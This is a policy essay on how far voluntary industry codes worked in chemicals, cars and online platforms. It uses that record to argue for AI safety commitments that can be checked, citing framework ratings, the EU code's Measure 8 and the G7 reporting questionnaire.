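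*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect. Neither result proves that certification had no effect, and both studies cover only its first six years. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who expects outside audits to make a weak code effective.

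The auditors certified a company's management practices, which probably explains part of the result, since a plant can have well-documented procedures and still emit as much as before. In terms of the inequality, certification made it more likely that someone would notice a missing procedure, but it added no new loss for high emissions. On accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that all plants, certified or not, already had good reasons to follow safety rules. They also note that American regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements by 2002, which would have left certification less to add.

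Responsible Care still relies on outside auditors. Nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The White House Accord on AI will also use auditors that the companies hire. If those auditors check only that a company has controls on paper, the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect safer models.

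### Carmakers: a clear target that no single company could miss

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's technical reference page *EU* gives the starting point as 186 grams in 1995 and lists an intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009. All of them hoped to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). The European Commission published a progress report every year.

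A missed target was therefore almost certain to be discovered. However, the target applied to ACEA's members as a group, so no single company could break the promise, and none would have to pay if the group fell short. A maker of heavy cars could rely on makers of small cars to meet the target.

The carmakers comfortably met the intermediate target, with an average of 162.5 grams in 2003. Progress then almost stopped. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) shows that the average fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006, from 160.7 to 159.7. By 2008 it was 152.3 grams, so the European makers had made a little under three quarters of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Korean makers came within three grams of their target in 2009, helped by a recession that changed what people bought.

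The yearly reports made it public that the promise was failing. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues that recognition of this failure inspired the binding targets that followed. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would legislate. Over the next two years, European makers' average emissions fell by 11.9 grams, almost as much as in the previous seven years combined. Record oil prices, new emissions-based car taxes in several countries, and weaker demand during the financial crisis also contributed. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of a law influenced companies more than the published shortfall did.

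The 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams for new cars, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Unlike the voluntary promise, it set a target for each manufacturer, or group of manufacturers that chose to pool their results, and made them pay for exceeding it.

Even so, carbon dioxide emissions fell only in the laboratory, where the official test took place. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024), the average real-world emissions of new cars did not drop between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers had concentrated on the laboratory result. *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024) reports the auditors' finding that carmakers had exploited loopholes in the test requirements. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had gone further and fitted 11 million cars with cheating software,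 although that scandal mainly concerned pollutants other than carbon dioxide.

A more realistic laboratory test became compulsory for new types of car in 2017 and closed many of the loopholes. Real-world emissions began to fall in 2020, when stricter targets took effect, mostly because people bought more electric cars. The Commission now collects readings from fuel meters inside new vehicles, so it can see whether the gap between laboratory and road results is growing again. Checks on manufacturers remain patchy. In two of the three countries the auditors visited, the responsible authorities had not carried out all the checks the law required.

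The binding rule changed behaviour a great deal, but for ten years it mostly changed how cars performed in the test. A penalty gives companies a strong reason to improve whatever number the regulator measures, and many will improve the number rather than the product if that is cheaper.

### Hate speech: results that rose and then fell

The EU's code on illegal hate speech shows what regular public testing can do when the code itself imposes no fines. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to it with the Commission in May 2016, and others joined later, as Pingen (2021) reports in *Commission*. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content where necessary.

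The Commission relied on organisations across the EU rather than on the companies' own accounts. For a few weeks at a time, these organisations reported content and recorded how the platforms responded. The seventh round involved 36 organisations from 21 countries. Because each round used a common method, outsiders could compare companies with each other and over time.

Results improved quickly at first. The companies removed 28% of the reported content in the first round, in December 2016, and 70% a year later. Over that year, the share they reviewed within 24 hours rose from 40% to 82%. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online continues* (2020) put removal at 71% and review within a day at 90%.

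The improvement then reversed. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* reports removal rates of 62.5% in 2021 and 63.6% in 2022. Review speed fell further, with companies reviewing 90.4% of reports within a day in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. Only TikTok became faster. The Commission kept measuring and publishing results throughout, so monitoring alone did not preserve the gains.

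The early rise is the best sign in any of the four codes that published tests can change conduct quickly, but there was no comparison group of platforms outside the code. Germany also passed a law in 2017 with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal content, and the threat of those fines may explain some of the improvement. A higher removal rate is also not always better, because a reported post may be legal.

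The decline in 2022 was also not clearly a breach, because the companies had promised to review only a majority of reports within 24 hours and still reviewed 64.4%. Their earlier results had been much better than the code required, so the Commission had little to object to except the trend. Another weakness is that the tests cover only part of the year. EU Reporter notes that comparable evaluations at other times produced different results, so a good score in one test period does not establish how a platform behaves in other months.

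Since January 2025, a revised version of the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Seven of the code's twelve signatories are very large services and must have their commitments independently audited every year. In a test in late 2025, the platforms that received relevant reports again reviewed most of them within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). All of those platforms except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, many apparently because the reporting organisations had used the wrong channel. The method has changed too much to compare the results with earlier rounds, so it's too early to say whether the audits have reversed the decline.

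### Disinformation: from self-reports to audits

The EU's code on disinformation started with much weaker checks. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it in October 2018, and the companies reported on their own conduct. In 2020, the Commission assessed the code and criticised its lack of shared definitions and performance indicators. The companies had produced plenty of information, but outsiders could not use it to compare their performance.

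A revised code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It required the largest platforms to report every six months on a common template, with figures for individual EU countries. This made the reports easier to compare, but the companies still supplied the data. They could also still leave, and the code set no consequence for doing so. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it, although it still had to obey the Digital Services Act.

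In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the text as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July. The Act already required very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit now covers their commitments under the code too. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond. The Commission can consider a broken commitment when judging whether a platform has met its legal duty to reduce serious risks, though a breach does not automatically lead to a fine.

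The companies could revise their commitments before the change took effect. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's commitments on fact-checking. An auditor can test a company only against the promises it still makes, so stronger checks can lead companies to promise less. Anyone who adds audits to an existing code should expect companies to drop some commitments and keep a public record of which ones each company gave up.

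It is hard to tell whether any of these stages reduced disinformation. Disinformation has no agreed measure comparable to grams of carbon dioxide, and the platforms mostly report actions they took, such as removing accounts or labelling posts. The code has become easier to check since 2018, but there is no good evidence yet that it has become more effective.

### Conditions that went with better results

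In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, to find out when facilities that had committed to self-regulation improved their compliance. These facilities were more likely to improve when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Those with a poor record were much less likely to follow through, which is a problem for any code meant to reform the worst performers.

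Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This does not fit the simple inequality, because a threat should have helped if companies only compared costs. Short and Toffel attribute the result to regulators' ability to strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A company that signs under threat may also care more about removing the threat than about changing its conduct. This seems true of the carmakers, who signed to avoid legislation.

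The finding is consistent with Short and Toffel's view that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement. It suggests that a regulator should routinely watch all companies closely, rather than use a specific threat to obtain a signature. Rewarding signatories with less scrutiny carries some risk for the same reason. In a separate study of a federal self-policing programme, Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of participating facilities. Those facilities also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, so the trust was apparently justified on average. The AI Office has made a similar offer to signatories of the EU code, and it would be wise to check occasionally that they deserve it.

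The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. Drawing on his work, King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of a public regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A plant operator that ignored the institute therefore risked being shut down.

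King draws a similar lesson in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. More effective programmes face outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. The later experience of the chemical industry and that of carmakers show that neither third parties nor a clear number is enough alone. Results were better when an outsider could test the conduct that mattered and individual companies stood to lose something if they did badly.

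### How far AI resembles these industries

Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation, so one serious accident could turn the public against all of them. That gives careful companies a reason to want a code, but it also gives careless ones a reason to use the code as cover. Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power does, so each can follow what the others do and a regulator can know them all individually. Unlike most other AI codes, the EU code also has a regulator behind it, the AI Office.

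AI developers compete much more intensely than American nuclear operators did. Nuclear operators had little to fear from a rival that spent less on safety, while AI developers race to release better models every few months. A developer that delays a release can therefore fall far behind, though how far depends heavily on whether its rivals delay too. Showing each company what the others are doing is probably one of the most valuable things monitoring could do for AI.

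AI also changes too fast for these older timetables. Responsible Care ran for about 15 years before outside certification became compulsory, and the carmakers had ten years to reach their target. A company that signed an AI code in 2023 has since replaced its models several times. By the time a ten-year study showed that an AI code had failed, the models it covered would be long obsolete.

A good result is also much harder to define for AI. Carmakers' results were measured in grams per kilometre, and even that measure was misleading for a decade because test conditions differed from those on the road. A developer could similarly tune a model to well-known safety tests. The most severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, may produce no visible harm for years and then a great deal at once, so a year without visible harm is little evidence of whether a company kept its promises. AI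 codes will therefore have to rely more on evidence about conduct than pollution codes do. The risk is that companies will perfect their procedures and change little else.

The chemical studies depended on reports of toxic releases that factories had to file every year, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, starting before the first company joined. AI has no equivalent reports. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries, and for AI it will remain so until companies outside the codes have to report the same facts as those inside.

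## Writing commitments that can be checked

Monitoring depends on how a code's commitments are worded. If two assessors reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, they may disagree about what the company promised, and more evidence will not resolve that. Whoever drafts the code has to settle what each commitment means before anyone signs.

A checkable commitment specifies who must do what, for which models, by when and to what threshold, and what evidence will show that they did it. The Seoul commitments set a clear deadline for safety frameworks but defined their content much less precisely, which is partly why METR and the Midas Project reached different counts of how many companies had complied.

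### A promise that no company can fail

In the Paris Call of November 2026, developers of frontier models promise to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". According to the text published by Government.nl, they will do so only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

If a signatory releases a powerful model without outside testing, it can say that such testing was not appropriate for this model, or that the risk was too low to justify it. A signatory that has never used outside evaluators can add that this is its existing practice. Nobody has the authority to overrule these claims, so a company keeps the promise whether it pays for months of outside testing or allows none.

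The announcement sounded much firmer than the text. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, President Macron wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models' risks. Signatories share the credit for the commitments as he described them, but critics can hold them only to what the text says.

The qualifiers have a purpose, since a minor update may not need new tests and the signatories differ. Hugging Face, for example, mainly hosts models built by others, and Synthesia makes software for producing videos. But a code can list its exceptions instead of letting each company decide its own. Elsewhere in the same declaration, developers promise to implement mechanisms that can shut down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use. That promise has no "where appropriate", so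 a developer without such a mechanism has broken it.

### Rewriting the promise step by step

The sentence on outside testing can be repaired one element at a time. The numbers here are only illustrations.

1. Who acts: "developers of frontier models" becomes "each signatory that trains a model". A platform that only hosts models is now clearly outside the promise.
2. Which models: the duty covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The count includes the training of any earlier model that the new one builds on.
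3. What they do: "support the evaluation" becomes "give access to the version intended for release and to a version without safeguards". The wording also names the risks to test for.
4. By when: the evaluator gets access at least 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use the model. A company can't avoid the deadline by calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
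5. To what threshold: the evaluator, rather than the company, decides whether the access was good enough to complete the tests.
6. What evidence: the company publishes a statement signed by the evaluator.

"Qualified" and "independent" also need a definition. The AI Office held a workshop on this question, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The simplest solution for a drafter is a public list of approved evaluators, kept by whoever runs the code. The result might read:

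> Each signatory that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on, will give an evaluator from the code's public list access to the model at least 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use it. The access will cover the version intended for release and a version without safeguards. It must be sufficient, in the evaluator's judgement, to test for help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of control. On the day of release, the signatory will publish the evaluator's signed statement of what it tested, when its access began, and whether that access was sufficient. An update needs no new test if the evaluator of the earlier version confirms in writing that its results still apply.

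Suppose a company gives an evaluator access on 10 May and opens a free preview to the public on 1 June, 22 days later. Any two assessors who read the evaluator's statement will find a breach, whereas under the original wording they could have disagreed with no way to settle the question.

A drafter can test the wording in the same way before anyone signs. Two people separately score a dozen invented cases, and the drafter rewrites any wording that led them to different scores. Some disagreement will probably remain, as it did between the two scorers in the White House study.

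The new wording establishes that testing took place, but not that the tests were good, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It also does not specify what the company must do if the evaluator finds something dangerous, which needs a separate commitment. Some companies that signed the Paris Call would surely refuse to sign this. A drafter who has to bargain would do better to shorten the 30 days than to drop the evaluator's statement, because an assessor can check a shorter deadline just as easily.

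### The wording of twelve safety frameworks

Companies' own safety frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

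The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

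| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
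| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision any company has published on each criterion. It would score three times the median, which means much of the better wording already exists in the industry.

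Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. For example, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on putting numbers to their thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would be meaningful. OpenAI did better on AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds, which an assessor could at least try to measure, is a generational improvement in a model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

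Commitments on safeguards were even vaguer, and no company set a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Four companies shared the highest score, 50%, for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short. One of them, xAI, says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The companies did much better on describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

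The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and a framework can score low by omitting a practice or by describing it loosely, so a score of 18% does not mean that 82% of the commitments are uncheckable. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high, or with a promise that it ignores. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because its wording was more explicit, while a broader rating by AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and three of the researchers had co-written the risk management scheme behind the criteria. The researchers disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

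Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, and the researchers scored them again. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI had promised in its draft that outside teams would test its safeguards, but in the final version it says only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Both changes lowered the companies' scores on the relevant criteria. Anthropic ranks first, but its scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3, which the study does not score and which no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally.

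### How the EU code is built

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code is much more detailed than the Paris Call. It has ten commitments, each divided into one or more measures. Each commitment states an aim in a sentence or two, and its measures set out what the signatory will do. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains them in simple terms.

| Commitment | What the signatory commits to |
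|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a framework for managing systemic risk |
| 2. Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model could pose |
| 3. Risk analysis | Analyse each of those risks, including by testing the model |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Apply safeguards throughout the model's life |
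| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| 7. Model reports | Report to the AI Office on the model and its risks |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who manages systemic risk, and give them resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track serious incidents and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. METR quotes the requirement that these tiers be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company still chooses where the tiers lie, but a tier defined only as "meaningful uplift" would not be enough.

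The chapter also uses "appropriate" many times, and it allows less detailed documentation where the risks are lower. Such wording is less of a problem here than in the Paris Call because the AI Office can disagree with a company about what is appropriate, ask for its reasons and demand changes. Drafters without a regulator to rely on need to be more precise.

### Commitment 8 in detail

Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and assign four responsibilities and to describe the arrangement in its safety framework. The last column of this table gives examples of questions an assessor could ask.

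| Responsibility | Who would usually hold it | A question with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Which committee reviewed the model's risks before release, and on what date? |
| Risk ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Does every identified risk have a named executive? |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Does this person also run research or product development? |
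| Risk assurance | Internal audit, sometimes with outside auditors | Did someone who took no part in the work report on it to the board this year? |

This division resembles the "three lines of defence" used in other industries. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version for AI developers, in which the research team is the first line, the risk management team the second and internal audit the third. The research team reports to the chief executive, while the other two report to the board or its committees, so an executive who wants to release a model on time can't silence the people who check the risks.

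Measure 8.1 also describes one arrangement, broadly the one in the table, that counts as compliance if a company adopts it in a way that suits its risks. One condition is that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. A company with a different structure may still comply, but it has to show that it does.

Measure 8.2 requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have appropriate resources: staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is appropriate, but they are less likely to disagree about how much computing time the risk team requested for its tests and how much it received.

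Measure 8.3 is the hardest to check. It requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The code lists signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A survey result is easy to verify, but a company could choose its questions to get a flattering answer.

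The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers how to interpret the whole commitment but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the measure, then compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for carrying out all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

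A checklist is useful because a company and an assessor can work through the same items. But this one arrived 15 months after the code, and by then signatories had had to decide for themselves what the measure meant. Several may need to make changes to meet it. In the SaferAI study, eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores are based on published frameworks, so some companies may have had either one without mentioning it.

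### Precise rules or goals

A drafter can write a precise rule, such as giving an evaluator 30 days of access, or set a goal and let each company decide how to meet it. Precise rules are easier to check, but they go out of date quickly. For example, the experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter expected the threshold of 10^25 operations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that it might soon stop covering the right models.

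Precise rules can also encourage box-ticking. A company could give an evaluator exactly 30 days of access but answer none of the evaluator's questions. When American chemical firms obtained certificates for their management procedures, researchers found that the certificates had no discernible effect on emissions.

Goals are more adaptable. Microsoft says in its framework, which METR quotes, that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. That is a fair point, but the flexibility makes companies harder to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the EU's requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has trouble telling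 whether a company has assessed the risks adequately.

On SaferAI's scale, the best published provisions would together score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Within risk treatment, the top score was 74% for security and 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance and security can borrow established practices from other industries, while good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If they are right, a code should set precise rules for governance and basic security, and goals for testing methods and safeguards.

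Deadlines, notifications and the contents of reports also suit precise rules. Measure 9.2 of the EU code lists what a serious incident report must contain. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), this includes the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also describe how they intend a model to behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this description must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. An assessor can tell at once whether an item is missing, but judging the quality of the items provided takes an expert.

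When a commitment states a goal, the company should write its own standard for meeting it before testing the model. Suppose the goal is to make sure a model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon. The company would record how it plans to measure that help, which result would count as too much, and why. It would give a dated copy to whoever administers the voluntary code. An assessor could hold the company to that standard, and biologists could judge whether the standard was good enough. Without the dated copy, a company could look at the results before choosing a threshold just above them.

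In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a similar measure on a larger scale, a public classification of the choices providers make about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Nobody currently requires providers to disclose these as decisions. The classification would make them visible without telling companies what to choose. This would help outsiders compare companies, though a company could disclose a poor choice and still keep to it.

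Measure 8.1 combines both approaches. It sets a general duty and describes one specific arrangement that counts as meeting it. Companies that want certainty can follow that arrangement, and others can use a different one if they are willing to defend it. This is probably the best model for commitments where good practice exists but companies differ in size and structure.

### Fitting duties to the supply chain

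The White House study recommended that commitments fit each company's role. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles: the provider that develops a model, the fine-tuner that trains it further, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the deployer that uses the product. One company may have several of these roles.

A sensible rule is to give each duty to the company that controls the relevant activity and holds the evidence. Only the provider can test a model before release or limit which of its employees can access the weights. A fine-tuner should retest whatever its training may have changed. An integrator knows which tools and data the product can reach, and a deployer such as a bank will often be the first to see the product fail with real customers. The bank could promise to report serious failures to the provider within a fixed number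 of days, but it would make little sense for it to promise to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

Models with downloadable weights need particular care because the developer can't control what happens to them after release. In the Paris Call, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, which is another commitment that no company can break. A checkable version would require the developer to measure before release how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, and to publish the result. Hugging Face could promise to show on each model's page whether the developer has published this result.

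The law leaves much of this chain uncovered. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 46% of provisions on assessing systemic risk place the duty on a public authority, and that only three provisions place it on deployers. A voluntary code can cover companies further along the chain, but only if they sign it. Providers can extend its coverage by writing the reporting duty into their customer contracts, and the code can require this.

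## Collecting evidence and scoring compliance

An assessor who knows exactly what a company promised still has to find out what it did, and most of the evidence comes from the company itself. A company fully controls its blog posts but has less control over a questionnaire, where someone else chooses the topics. It has almost no control over what a frustrated customer or employee tells a regulator.

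### Companies' own accounts

Blog posts, safety frameworks and progress pages show what a company claimed in public and when, but they cannot establish that the claims are true. They also tend to omit failures, because few companies volunteer them.

A company's statements about itself are more credible when they make it look worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An assessor can probably take that admission at face value, but would need independent evidence to accept a claim from OpenAI that the same testing was rigorous.

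### The G7 questionnaire

The OECD's reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima code, which opened in February 2025, puts the same questions to every participant. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on advanced AI systems
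- governance and incident management
- marking AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- research on safety and on risks to society
- advancing human and global interests

The questions were open-ended, and answers had no page limit. Organisations from eligible countries could take part if they developed or deployed advanced AI, so the participants were a very mixed group.

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. The participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a South Korean preparatory school and a few tiny consultancies.

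The list has 35 reports from 2026, up to 19 November. Sixteen organisations reported for a second time, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 19 newcomers included Cohere and ten French organisations, probably because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme. Nine of the original 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again. Meta, Mistral and xAI are still missing, although Meta and Mistral helped to develop the questionnaire.

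The second cycle used a new version, launched in May 2026, with a simpler structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them had a report on the list by 19 November, and Amazon and Mistral were among those without one.

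### What the answers contained

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks for society as a whole and described more advanced evaluations. Organisations that develop highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Watermarking and similar tools were still uncommon, though larger firms were piloting them. Several participants also said that writing their report had clarified who was responsible for what inside the company, which is useful even if no outsider reads it.

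Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten mixed the two. A reader comparing how two companies test their models may therefore find test procedures in one report and a general policy in the other. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked.

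The questions were part of the problem, because many took the form "Does your organisation do X?" and did not ask how. The reports also varied widely in length. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60. Some of the model developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own documents instead. Such links make monitoring harder, because a company can edit the linked page after submitting its report.

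For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the reporting companies, most of whom had drafted their company's answers. Some had mainly rearranged information already public. In those cases the questionnaire made existing claims easier to find and compare but produced no new evidence.

Nobody verifies the answers. Under the rules for piloting the new version, set out in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but the OECD does not look for such cases, so somebody else would have to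 find them.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports make clear which parts have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what result. This seems well worth adding, because it would take very little effort and a company with no audit would have to say so. The OECD is publishing its analysis of the second cycle in instalments, the first of which is *Inside AI risk management*.

For now, the questionnaire can show which companies were willing to answer, which subjects they avoided, and how their answers changed from year to year, but not whether they kept to the code.

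### Model documentation and incident reports

A model card or system card describes one model, so a company cannot fill it with general policy as easily. It can also show that a test was not run. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. But documentation cannot show which tests a company ran but did not report, and outsiders can repeat only the tests that work on the public version of the model.

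Documentation can also be complete without being useful. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, argues in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that the drafters of the EU code's Transparency chapter missed chances to use existing research on meaningful transparency. It warns that poor transparency practices can create a false sense of security.

Incident reports are valuable because they record events rather than intentions, but their number is a poor measure of conduct. The OECD's secretary-general has said that AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Far more people used AI in 2025 and far more journalists wrote about it, so the rise does not establish that companies became less careful. A company with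 many users will have more incidents than a small one, and a company that reports none may not be looking for them.

An assessor should score how quickly and completely a company reports serious incidents, rather than how often. The best check is to compare its reports with press coverage and court records. If a newspaper describes a serious incident that the company knew about but never reported, the assessor has good evidence of a breach.

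### Complaints from customers and reports from staff

Business customers see how a model behaves in real use, and they have contracts and technical documents that the public never sees. They can show that a provider withheld information it owed them, or that a model does not match its description. But they know little about what happened before release, and those that depend on a provider may hesitate to complain. Some customers also compete with the provider, which gives them other reasons to complain.

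Employees are the only source outside management's control on whether a company follows its own procedures. An engineer may know that a safety test never took place, or that an executive overruled the result of one. But each employee sees only part of the company, some have grudges, and all risk their careers by reporting. A report from staff is usually a reason to ask for documents rather than proof in itself.

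The EU now has three channels for such evidence, all run by the AI Office.

| Channel | Opened | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
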